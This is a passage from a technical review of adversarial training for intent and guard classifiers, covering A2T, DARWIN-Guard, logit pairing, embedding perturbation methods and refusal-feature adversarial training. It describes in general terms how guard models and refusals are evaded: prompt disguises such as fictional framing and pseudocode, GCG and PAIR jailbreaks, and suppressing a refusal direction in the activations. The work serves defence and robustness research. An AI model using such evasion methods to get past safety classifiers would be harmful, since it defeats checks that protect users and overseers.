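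Yoo and Qi first trained the classifier for one epoch, or one pass through the data, without any attacks, and then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, they shuffled the data and attacked messages until they had enough new samples to equal 20% of the training set, skipping any message on which the attack failed. They then trained on all the clean data plus the new samples, weighting every example equally, and discarded the samples afterwards. Attacking before each epoch instead of before each small batch means the attack and the training don't have to share memory, but the samples are slightly out of date by the end of the epoch.

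The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after this training. All five attacks swap words, but only A2T was used in it.

| Attack | IMDB reviews, before | After | Single-sentence reviews, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
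| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

On the long IMDB reviews, training on A2T also helped against the four other attacks, though usually much less than against A2T itself. On single-sentence reviews, it barely helped against three of them. Some of TextFooler's remaining successes are probably edits that changed the meaning, since the original TextFooler lacks A2T's strict filters. Still, bank queries are about as short as the single-sentence reviews, so a bank shouldn't expect training on one word-swapping attack to help much against the others.

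Clean accuracy rose slightly on both kinds of review, from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and from 85.4% to 85.6% on single sentences. When Yoo and Qi had BERT propose the replacement words instead, clean accuracy fell on all four of their datasets. They think this is because BERT suggests words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning, which would put wrong labels into the training data.

### DARWIN-Guard

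DARWIN-Guard, a guard classifier from July 2026, applies the loop to whole prompts instead of single words. It started as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open guard model with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set, in their original form. But the attacker from *DARWIN* got disguised versions of 99.7% of HarmBench's prompts past it, using fewer than three queries on average.

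The attacker has a pool of disguise strategies, such as fictional framing or rewriting a request as pseudocode, which grew from 50 to 200 during development. A small language model, Mistral-7B, applies the strategies to prompts. The attacker learns from the guard's decisions which strategies to try next. Training lasted 20 rounds, each with these steps:

1. The attacker disguises harmful prompts so that the guard will pass them, and harmless prompts so that the guard will flag them. It makes up to 20 attempts per prompt and keeps the first that works. If none works, it keeps the last.
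2. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, compares each disguised prompt with the original and removes it if the task or the correct label has changed.
3. The training set for the round contains 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised prompts, plus the original versions of all 250.
4. The guard trains on these 500 examples once, starting from the previous round's parameters.

When all 20 attempts fail, the last one is kept, so the disguised prompts include some that the guard already classifies correctly. This may be useful, since Kaushik and colleagues found that including failed attempts in question answering usually improved results on other tests.

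The guard is trained on only 10,000 examples over the 20 rounds, which is very few for a language model. Making them takes far more work, because for 250 prompts the attacker may have to write 5,000 disguises in a single round, and the guard has to classify each one.

If $x$ is an original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ its disguised version and $y$ their shared label, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

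The first term is the cross-entropy on disguised prompts, the same loss used in ordinary training. The second is the cross-entropy on the original prompts, which discourages the guard from getting worse at plain prompts as it learns to handle disguised ones. *DARWIN* sets $\lambda$ to 1, so the two terms have equal weight.

### Why harmless prompts need disguises too

If only the harmful prompts in the training data are disguised, the classifier can lower its loss by flagging the disguise without learning to recognise the request inside it.

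Suppose a classifier adds up evidence of harm into a score and flags any prompt that scores above zero. In this invented example, a harmful request written as role-play scores −1, a 27% probability of harm, so the classifier misses it. A harmless request in the same form scores −4, or about 2%. Training can fix the miss by adding 4 points to anything written as role-play. The harmful request then scores 3, or 95%, and its loss falls from 1.31 to 0.05. But the harmless request now scores 0, or 50%, and a slightly larger adjustment would make the classifier flag it.

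If the training data contains no harmless role-play, this side effect never raises the loss, so nothing in the loss keeps training from adding more than 4 points for role-play. If the data contains one harmless role-play prompt for each harmful one, every extra point for role-play lowers the loss on the harmful prompt and raises it on the harmless one. The combined loss is lowest at 2.5 points, where it is 0.40. It can fall further only if the guard gets better at distinguishing the two requests.

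*DARWIN* tested this by varying how training used harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each version let through. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless prompts meant to reveal over-blocking.

| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Disguises on harmful prompts only | 81.5% | 59.0% |
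| No harmless prompts at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

When trained without disguised harmless prompts, the guard flagged almost a fifth of PIQA's everyday questions. The questions were not deliberately disguised, but each prompt combined a question with its answer choices, and the guard may have learned to flag any unusual format.

Both weaker versions had higher recall, meaning they caught a larger share of harmful prompts. A developer who looked only at recall would have picked the guard that blocks three quarters of the harmless prompts in JBB-Benign. In practice, most messages to a guard are harmless, so even a much lower false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

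### DARWIN-Guard's results

DARWIN-Guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average over nine benchmarks. The next best guard, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 89.0%, and Qwen3Guard, the model DARWIN-Guard started from, caught 84.7%. About two fifths of the improvement over Qwen3Guard comes from one benchmark, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52.0% to 90.0%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts, recall rose from 80.4% to 95.2%.

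DARWIN-Guard let through nearly 100% of harmless prompts on six standard benchmarks, but these cover subjects such as school science and arithmetic, which few guards should flag. On XSTest, which tests for over-blocking, it let through 97.6% of the safe prompts, compared with 94.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. On JBB-Benign, it let through 80.0%, compared with YuFeng-XGuard's 59.0%. DARWIN-Guard's training data probably helped it on these two tests, because nine tenths of the examples were harmless and the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, which is itself a benchmark of over-blocking.

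*DARWIN* also compares the full loop with simpler versions that had the same attack budget and number of training samples.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, with no further training | 84.7% |
| Static augmentation with samples from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Repeated attacks with a fixed set of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Repeated attacks with a fixed set of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
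| A growing set of strategies, without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

Static augmentation, which uses a fixed set of samples, produced almost half of the improvement. Repeatedly attacking the current guard with the same 200 strategies added another 2.9 points. Feedback from the guard, which the attacker uses to choose and refine its strategies, added 3.3 points in the full loop. These comparisons include recall but not pass rates, which matter because the versions trained with fewer harmless prompts had higher recall as a result of flagging more of everything.

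The loop also helped against attack families excluded from training. On a fixed set of these attacks, the success rate was 54% against an early version of the guard and 26% against the final one. The success rate was 38% without feedback from the current guard, and 49% when the attacker used only its first 50 strategies.

### The share and weight of adversarial samples

Too many adversarial samples can make a classifier worse at everything, although the clearest example comes from question answering. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained models to find answers in passages with a misleading sentence added by an attacker. They varied the share of attacked passages in the training data for ELECTRA-small, which has only 14 million parameters.

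| Adversarial share of training data | Accuracy on attacked passages | Accuracy on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| 20% | 66.6% | 62.9% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| 50% | 45.6% | 44.9% |

Accuracy fell even on attacked passages when they made up more than 20% of the training data. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that the model was too small to learn both attacked and unaltered passages.

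Another possible reason for the harm at higher adversarial shares is the loss of ordinary training data, rather than the share itself. The study had only 1,779 adversarial training examples before any augmentation, so unless it repeated some of them, the 50% mixture contained at most 1,779 ordinary examples. The study gives a size only for the 20% mixture, which had more than 10,000 examples.

A larger version of the model, with 110 million parameters, had no such trade-off at a 20% share. Its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 88.4% on attacked passages and from 85.5% to 90.0% on ordinary ones. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh didn't try higher shares with it.

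In classification, the share of adversarial samples seems to matter less. When Yoo and Qi varied the number of A2T samples from none to as many as there were clean reviews, adding 20% gave the most robust model, but other amounts did nearly as well. DARWIN-Guard still handled ordinary prompts well when half of its training examples were disguised prompts. However, it is hundreds of times larger than ELECTRA-small and was already a capable guard before the loop began.

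The weight of the adversarial loss matters as well as the number of samples. If the training data has $N_c$ clean examples and $N_a$ adversarial ones, and each adversarial example has weight $w$, then the adversarial examples' share of the total weight is

$$\frac{w N_a}{N_c + w N_a}$$

A2T uses adversarial samples equal to 20% of the clean data, each with a weight of 1, so they make up 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of the total training weight. In DARWIN-Guard, they make up 50%. A developer can reach the same share with many lightly weighted samples or a few heavily weighted ones, but using many keeps more variety. A fair test of different shares should hold the amount of clean data constant, so that a drop in accuracy can't come from having less of it.

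### How many rounds, and whether to restart

More rounds give the attacker more chances to find new weaknesses. *DARWIN* saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and ran every saved attacker against every saved guard. Later attackers were better at fooling early guards. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of prompts against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Later guards were also better at resisting early attackers, but new attacks still worked on every guard to some extent, so the loop had no natural end. Stopping after a few rounds can also mislead. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues on a different language task, human-written adversarial data was worse than ordinary data for the first four rounds and better later.

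At the start of each round, a developer can continue training the current classifier or restart from the original language model with all the samples collected so far. DARWIN-Guard and A2T continue training, while Kassem and Saad train a new classifier from scratch. None of these studies compares the two options directly.

Continuing to train the existing classifier takes much less compute than retraining it from scratch. DARWIN-Guard trains on batches of 32 examples, so each round takes only about 16 parameter updates. The main risk is that the model forgets what it learned earlier. DARWIN-Guard seems to have avoided this, since its later versions still resisted early attackers. Its very low learning rate may have helped, as may its attacker's continued use of old strategies.

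Restarting prevents the order of the rounds from affecting the result, but it repeats most of the training each time and only works if the developer has kept the old samples. This is feasible for a bank assistant built on BERT, but continuing is more practical for an 8-billion-parameter guard. The developer can then check for forgetting by testing each new version against attackers saved from earlier rounds.

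### Training with few labels

Adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate than ordinary training when labelled data is scarce. A company launching a new assistant, for example, may have only a few dozen labelled messages. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) studied this problem using between 32 and 256 labelled texts, though their classifiers detected machine-written text, not intent. With 32 texts from the OUTFOX dataset, ordinary training gave RoBERTa 88.2% accuracy, while two earlier adversarial training methods, RADAR and GREATER, gave 77.3% and 68.9%.

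Duan and colleagues' method, REACT, reached 95.6%. It trains on clean texts for three epochs and then runs the attack loop for three more. In each step, Llama-3.2-3B rewrites a training text to make it sound more human. A helper classifier chooses two texts from a growing pool to include in the prompt, the most human-sounding one as an example to imitate and the most machine-sounding one as a style to avoid.

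Two features of the loss help keep training stable. The cross-entropy on the rewrite has a weight of 0.5, so with one rewrite per text, adversarial samples have a third of the total cross-entropy weight. Another term compares the embeddings of a text and its rewrite, and pushes their cosine similarity to at least 0.9 if they have the same label or to at most 0.3 if they don't. Each pair therefore provides some information on its own, even in REACT's batches of two.

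Averaged over four datasets and four training-set sizes, REACT's accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 88.4% for plain RoBERTa. Four attacks had an average success rate of 10.0% against REACT and 21.4% against RoBERTa. The true difference in success rate is probably larger, because RoBERTa's average excludes two difficult settings where its accuracy was too low for the success rate to be meaningful.

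The quality of the rewrites made a large difference. On RAID, the hardest of the four datasets, attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time against plain RoBERTa trained on 256 texts. REACT lowered this to 20.1%. But when Duan and colleagues replaced the two examples from the pool with a plain instruction to sound human, the success rate rose to 61.7%. Training against a weak attacker can therefore leave a model easier to fool than no adversarial training would.

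Developers of intent classifiers can't copy REACT's labelling, though. REACT correctly labels every rewrite as machine-written, even when a person wrote the original, because Llama wrote the new version. But rewriting a message doesn't change its intent. A guard trained to treat every rewritten prompt as harmful would misclassify the harmless ones, an error that DARWIN-Guard's disguised harmless prompts are meant to prevent.

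### Logit pairing for a voice assistant

Earlier work applied these ideas directly to intent classifiers. Voice assistants usually need to identify both the intent of a request and its details, known as slots. In a request for tomorrow's weather in Sydney, the intent is to get a forecast, and the slots are the date and the place.

In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati and colleagues (2019) worked on a Facebook model that handled 11 intents about weather and alarms. They altered requests by translating them into Czech or Spanish and back, or by adding noise partway through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. For the test set, they kept only the altered requests that changed the model's predicted intent, and had people relabel them.

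They first tried static augmentation with back-translated training requests. Each paraphrase kept the original intent, and the existing model labelled its slots. The alternative was logit pairing, which adds a penalty when the model gives a request and its paraphrase different scores. The logits $z_k$ are the scores for the $K$ intents before softmax turns them into probabilities. For the intent alone, the loss is

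$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(z_k(x) - z_k(x')\bigr)^2$$

where $x'$ is the paraphrase and $\lambda$ is 0.01. A similar term covers the slots. Suppose there are two intents, and the model scores them 4 and 1 for the original request but 2 and 3 for the paraphrase. The mean squared difference is 4, which adds 0.04 to the loss. The pairing term doesn't use the correct intent, so it can make the two predictions agree even when both are wrong. It will also teach the model a mistake if the paraphrase has changed the intent.

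In the table, a request counts as correct only if the model gets the intent and every slot right.

| Training | Ordinary requests | Altered requests, average | Altered by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.1% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
| Static augmentation, Czech and Spanish | 86.4% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Logit pairing, Spanish | 84.7% | 37.2% | 31.7% |
| Both methods, Czech and Spanish | 83.6% | 41.3% | 32.6% |

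Static augmentation worked better without logit pairing. On its own, it raised accuracy on altered requests by 11 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by less than a point. Adding logit pairing raised accuracy on altered requests by one more point but lowered it on ordinary ones by almost three. Logit pairing also removed the improvement on autoencoder requests, which neither method had used in training.

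Every test request had changed the undefended model's prediction, which could exaggerate these gains because a different model might get some right by chance. The effect is probably small, since accuracy on altered requests rose by only 2 points when Einolghozati and colleagues combined five undefended models trained with different random settings.

### Balancing intents and slots

A model that predicts intents and slots together creates another difficulty for adversarial training, because an attack can raise the total loss while barely affecting one of the two predictions. Cao, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, attacked such a model by shifting its embeddings instead of editing the text. The loss on slots was sometimes about ten times the loss on intents, so the attack could raise the total a lot with little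 effect on intent prediction.

They therefore added a term that compares the relative damage to each task:

$$\alpha = \left| \frac{L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{intent}} - L_{\text{intent}}}{L_{\text{intent}} + \beta} - \frac{L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{slot}} - L_{\text{slot}}}{L_{\text{slot}} + \beta} \right|$$

The superscript marks the loss under attack, and $\beta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If an attack raises the intent loss from 0.10 to 0.11 and the slot loss from 1.0 to 1.5, the relative increases are 10% and 50%, so $\alpha$ is 0.4. Training minimises $\alpha$ together with the clean and adversarial losses, which encourages the model to be equally resistant to attack on both tasks.

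Cao and colleagues tested a small network on ATIS, a set of airline queries, and on the SNIPS assistant commands. They also added random typos to one slot word and one nearby word in each test message. The table shows the network's intent accuracy.

| Training | ATIS, clean | ATIS, typos | SNIPS, clean | SNIPS, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 89.3% | 96.6% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial | 95.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
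| Adversarial, with the balance term | 96.7% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 93.3% |

The balance term helped with both clean and misspelled messages. On ATIS, though, it raised accuracy slightly more on clean messages, so it seems to have improved the model in general more than its resistance to typos. The typos were also random, which makes them a much easier test than an attack that searches for the classifier's mistakes.

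With BERT in place of the small network, adversarial training with the balance term raised intent accuracy on misspelled messages only slightly, from 94.0% to 94.4% on ATIS and from 94.8% to 95.1% on SNIPS. BERT without adversarial training was already more accurate on these messages than the small network with it.

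## Training on perturbed embeddings instead of perturbed text

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to searching for text that fools the classifier. A developer can avoid that search by altering the embeddings that the model looks up for each word or piece of a word. Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient shows how to shift them to raise the loss, as it does for the pixels of an image. The developer then trains the model on the shifted embeddings with the original message's label.

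### One step up the gradient

Let $v$ be the embeddings of a message with label $y$, and let $g = \nabla_v L(\theta, v, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to them. A small shift $\delta$ changes the loss to about $L(v) + g \cdot \delta$. Of all shifts of length $\varepsilon$, the one that raises this estimate most points along the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

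This is the fast gradient method (FGM), which researchers first developed for images and adapted to text classifiers in 2017. A common variant uses only the sign of each entry in $g$, so it moves every number in the embeddings up or down by $\varepsilon$.

A model can make this kind of training ineffective by enlarging its embeddings, because a shift of fixed length then has little effect. Cao and colleagues, who used FGM on their model for intents and slots, prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

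Suppose that an embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds, and that the word "arrived" in "My replacement card never arrived" has the embedding (0.50, 0.30). In this invented example, shifting it by $(a, b)$ changes the bank assistant's loss to

$$L = 0.20 + 0.3a + 0.4b - b^2$$

The gradient at the starting point is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the shift is also (0.3, 0.4), and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.29. A linear estimate from the gradient gives 0.45, which is too high because the loss flattens out as $b$ grows.

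### Several smaller steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient after each of several smaller steps:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_2}\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at $v + \delta_t$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shortens any shift longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and the same limit of 0.5, the example goes as follows:

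| Step | Gradient before the step | Shift after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.15, 0.20) | 0.285 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0) | (0.65, 0.20), shortened to (0.48, 0.15) | 0.38 |

PGD reaches a higher loss than FGM because it changes direction once $b$ stops increasing the loss. The correct intent's probability falls from 82% to 68%, which is high enough for the classifier to label the message correctly. The shifted message is still useful for training because its loss is higher than the original's.

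FGM trains on the sum of the original loss and the loss after its single step, here 0.20 + 0.29 = 0.49. PGD in its basic form trains only on the loss after the last step, 0.38. A third method, FreeLB, takes the same steps as PGD but trains on the average of the losses after each step, about 0.34.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025), worked out what this difference does. If each step $s_t$ is $\alpha$ times the gradient, it raises the loss by about $\lVert s_t \rVert^2/\alpha$. The loss after $k$ steps is then roughly

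$$L(v + \delta_k) \approx L(v) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert s_t \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the sum measures how sensitive the model is to the shifts. In FreeLB, later steps affect fewer of the averaged losses, so they have less weight. With five steps, the sensitivity terms have a total weight of 5 in PGD and 3 in FreeLB. PGD should therefore make a classifier more robust than FreeLB, but also reduce its clean accuracy more.

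### Why the shifted point need not be a word

In the example, PGD moves "arrived" to (0.98, 0.45). If "landed" is the next closest word, at (1.60, 0.90), the new point is still closer to "arrived", and converting it back to text would return the original message. Real models have tens of thousands of word pieces in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so almost no point in that space is the embedding of a word piece.

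Perturbing embeddings saves the developer from having to check rewritten messages for wrong labels, although the label is safe only if the shift is small. However, no attacker can send these perturbed inputs. An attacker can only send real words or characters, and the embedding of a synonym may be much farther than $\varepsilon$ from that of the original word. For this reason, the 2017 paper that applied FGM to text proposed it only as regularisation, a way to make a model do better on new, ordinary messages.

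### Contrastive adversarial training

*Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (Pan, Hang and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for that use in intent classification. It applies the sign version of the one-step method to the model's whole table of word embeddings instead of to each message, so every occurrence of a word in a batch of messages gets the same perturbation.

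They trained RoBERTa-Large on both the original and the shifted version of each message. They also added a contrastive loss, which pulls the two versions' embeddings together and pushes other messages' embeddings away. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ represent the two versions of a message, this loss is

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

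where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over every other original or shifted message in the batch. With 32 messages per batch, each pair is contrasted with 62 other versions. The loss is small only when a message is much more similar to its own shifted version than to any of these.

The table shows accuracy on three intent datasets. The difficult messages are the test messages that share the least vocabulary with the training examples for their intent.

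| Test messages | Training | CLINC150 | Banking77 | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary | 97.4% | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| All | Full method | 98.0% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| All | Full method, half the data | 97.1% | 94.2% | 92.3% |
| Difficult | Ordinary | 91.1% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| Difficult | Shifted embeddings only | 90.8% | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| Difficult | Full method | 92.1% | 87.3% | 90.8% |

The average gain was 1 point on all messages and 2 points on the difficult ones. On Banking77, the method correctly classified about 34 more of the 3,080 test messages, and about 27 of those were among the 770 difficult ones. Most of the benefit therefore went to customers who phrased a request in an unusual way. The contrastive loss added 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.7 for the shifted embeddings.

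With half the training data, the method nearly matched ordinary training on all of it. This would be useful to a company with few labelled messages, but Pan and colleagues don't report how ordinary training does with half the data. If it loses only a point or so, less of the result is due to the method. They also tried many combinations of three settings that ordinary training doesn't have, and this additional tuning may account for some of the gains.

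None of these figures measures robustness to an attacker. The difficult messages are real requests that nobody altered to fool the classifier, and Pan and colleagues ran no attacks. A classifier could improve on unusual wording and still fail when an attacker searches for the most damaging synonym.

### Comparison with training on text

Altinisik and colleagues compared the two approaches on sentiment classifiers rather than intent classifiers. They trained BERT on film reviews in seven ways and attacked each version with four word-swapping methods, including TextFooler and A2T.

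Two of the training methods, back-translation and SSMBA, were static augmentation. SSMBA masked some words and had a language model fill the gaps. Three methods attacked the text during training: A2T, a version of A2T in which BERT proposes the replacement words, and BERT-Attack, which also takes its replacements from BERT. The last two methods shifted the embeddings in up to three small steps. One was PGD with the original loss added. The other, called LDS here, looked for the shift that most changed the model's prediction, regardless of the correct label.

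The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks, the clean accuracy, and the training time on the long IMDB reviews.

| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, single sentences | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, single sentences | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 79 |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 211 |
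| SSMBA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 85.2% | 113 |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 83.6% | 1,601 |
| A2T with BERT's words | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 83.9% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 1,495 |
| LDS | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 163 |
| PGD | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 158 |

PGD gave the highest clean accuracy on both datasets but almost no protection on single sentences, and on IMDB it made the attacks slightly more successful. Training against attacks on the text usually made the model more robust but lowered clean accuracy by about 1 or 2 points. It also took around ten times as long as PGD.

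Altinisik and colleagues attribute the robustness of text-based training to the fact that training and testing both involve swapping words. They attribute its lower clean accuracy to swaps that changed a review's meaning and made its label wrong. Back-translation takes the whole sentence into account, which makes such mistakes less likely. Long reviews also give it more room to produce varied samples, which may be why it did so well on IMDB. It gave the best average robustness on that dataset without attacking the model, in about an eighth of the time A2T took. For a developer on a small budget, back-translation looks like a better first choice than word-swapping or shifted embeddings.

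To explain PGD's better clean accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular parts of speech. With PGD, the share of matching words for the top adjective neurons rose from 13% to 60%, which they take as a sign that neurons became more specialised. But the share for past-tense verbs fell from 100% to 0%, and each figure comes from only 5 to 15 words, so the explanation remains very uncertain.

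The effect also differs widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On IMDB, PGD training lowered A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T uses gradients to choose which words to swap, while TextFooler does not. PGD training may simply make gradients less useful for finding the important words. If so, testing only with gradient-guided attacks could make the classifier look safer than it is.

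### Larger shifts and later tests

More recent studies find that PGD and FreeLB do give some protection. These studies also tested text classifiers, but not intent classifiers. The table shows accuracy under the TextFooler attack. SST-2 is another set of short film reviews. The second row comes from *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), and the last row comes from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025).

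| Study | Reviews | Ordinary BERT | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | SST-2 | 8.1% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | SST-2 | 6.3% | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Bouri and Saoud | IMDB | 10.3% | 26.0% | 29.0% |

The size of the shift probably explains part of the disagreement with Altinisik and colleagues, who limited its length to 0.003. Zhu and colleagues used a step size of 0.04. When they varied the step size on SST-2, larger steps made the model more robust but less accurate on ordinary reviews, and very large ones made training fail. Small shifts thus mostly improve clean accuracy rather than robustness. At a step size of 0.04, PGD lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.3% to 89.1%, while FreeLB hardly changed it, as the two methods' weights would suggest.

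Zhu and colleagues also let training adjust the weight of each step, which raised PGD's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 13.0% to 16.1%. Accuracy rose to 52.5% when they added reviews edited by TextFooler to the training data, though testing with the same attack that produced those reviews inflates this figure. Still, shifted embeddings alone were a weak defence in this test, since the classifier got at least five in six reviews wrong under attack.

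### Changing the embeddings without an attack

A developer can also try to make the embeddings harder to attack. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed such a method for intent classifiers in *Improving Robustness of Intent Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that the usual classification head doesn't encourage the model to keep different intents well apart, which makes adversarial samples easy to find.

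Qi and colleagues' training method pulls the embeddings of messages with the same intent closer together. It also gives each intent a fixed reference point, or anchor, and arranges the anchors to minimise the overall probability of misclassification. To keep that arrangement during training, it restricts the anchors to a Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. If "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" form two tight, distant clusters, an edit has to move a message's embedding farther to change its label. Qi and colleagues report significantly better robustness than their baselines, while accuracy on ordinary messages stayed high.

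Wang and colleagues instead remove part of every message's representation. The last layer of the model produces an embedding for each token, and these form the rows of a matrix $X$. Their method finds the direction $u$, of length one, that accounts for the largest share of $X$, and subtracts it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xu)u^{\top}$$

They suspect that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so removing the strongest one should leave fewer weak spots. The model then trains as usual, with no adversarial samples. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, more than twice what PGD achieved, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. The gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5, a newer text-generating model, whose accuracy under attack rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing five directions raised this to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. Many current guard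 classifiers are built on models like Qwen, so they may not benefit much.

Bouri and Saoud limit how much any change in the embeddings can affect the output. For each input number $j$ and output number $i$, they compute an upper bound $M_{ij}$ on how quickly the output can change with the input. A shift $\delta$ can then change output $i$ by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

If the bounds are 0.2 and 0.5, the shift (0.3, 0.4) can change the output by at most 0.26. Training adds the sum of all the bounds to the loss, which makes the model's output less sensitive to small shifts. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose from 10.3% for ordinary BERT to 90.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

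That would make word-swapping almost harmless, so the result needs to be confirmed with attacks designed to defeat this defence. Bouri and Saoud derive their bounds for three older or simpler types of network, which used embeddings from BERT. The bounds don't cover transformers like BERT, so they don't limit how far its output moves when an attacker swaps a word. The 90.6% was measured against one attack, and the bounds don't guarantee the same result against others.

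### Perturbing the activations of chat models

Recent work on chat models shifts their activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, build on the finding that a single direction in these activations largely determines whether a model refuses a request. They estimate this direction, the refusal feature, by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

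Four quite different kinds of jailbreak all moved harmful requests towards the harmless side along this direction. When Yu and colleagues restored the original value during an attack, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. They therefore used the direction to simulate attacks during training:

1. Every four training steps, recompute the refusal feature in each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
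2. Remove the feature from the activations of some harmful requests, so that they resemble harmless ones.
3. Train the model to refuse these requests anyway.
4. Train it on harmless requests with helpful answers, leaving their activations alone.

When trained on perturbed embeddings, the model has to learn other signs that a request is harmful. The table compares this method with other ways of training Mistral-7B. GCG appends a string of tokens to the request, and PAIR uses a language model to revise failed jailbreaks. The harmless requests come from XSTest, and the last column gives the number of forward passes per training step.

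| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | Forward runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 92.4% | |
| Refusals without an attack | 57.5% | 43.4% | 88.4% | 1 |
| Refusals of GCG's prompts | 22.7% | 39.5% | 80.0% | 2,566 |
| Shifted input embeddings | 19.9% | 45.7% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Refusal feature removed | 16.6% | 21.8% | 88.4% | 1.5 |

Training on shifted embeddings protected the model about as well as training on GCG's prompts, unlike in the sentiment results of Altinisik and colleagues. This may be partly because GCG's strings don't have to be synonyms, so they can move the model's activations in many more directions. Removing the refusal feature worked best overall and needed far less computation, though shifting the input embeddings worked slightly better against GCG on Llama-3-8B. The jailbreaks that still worked often made the model answer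 in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues estimated the refusal feature from ordinary instructions and suggest using more varied ones.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates a wider range of attacks without using any known jailbreaks. It takes a model's activations for harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for directions that shift them into a jailbroken state. It then trains a separate component to push such states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests unchanged. Across three chat models and six families of jailbreak, most attack success rates were below 5%.

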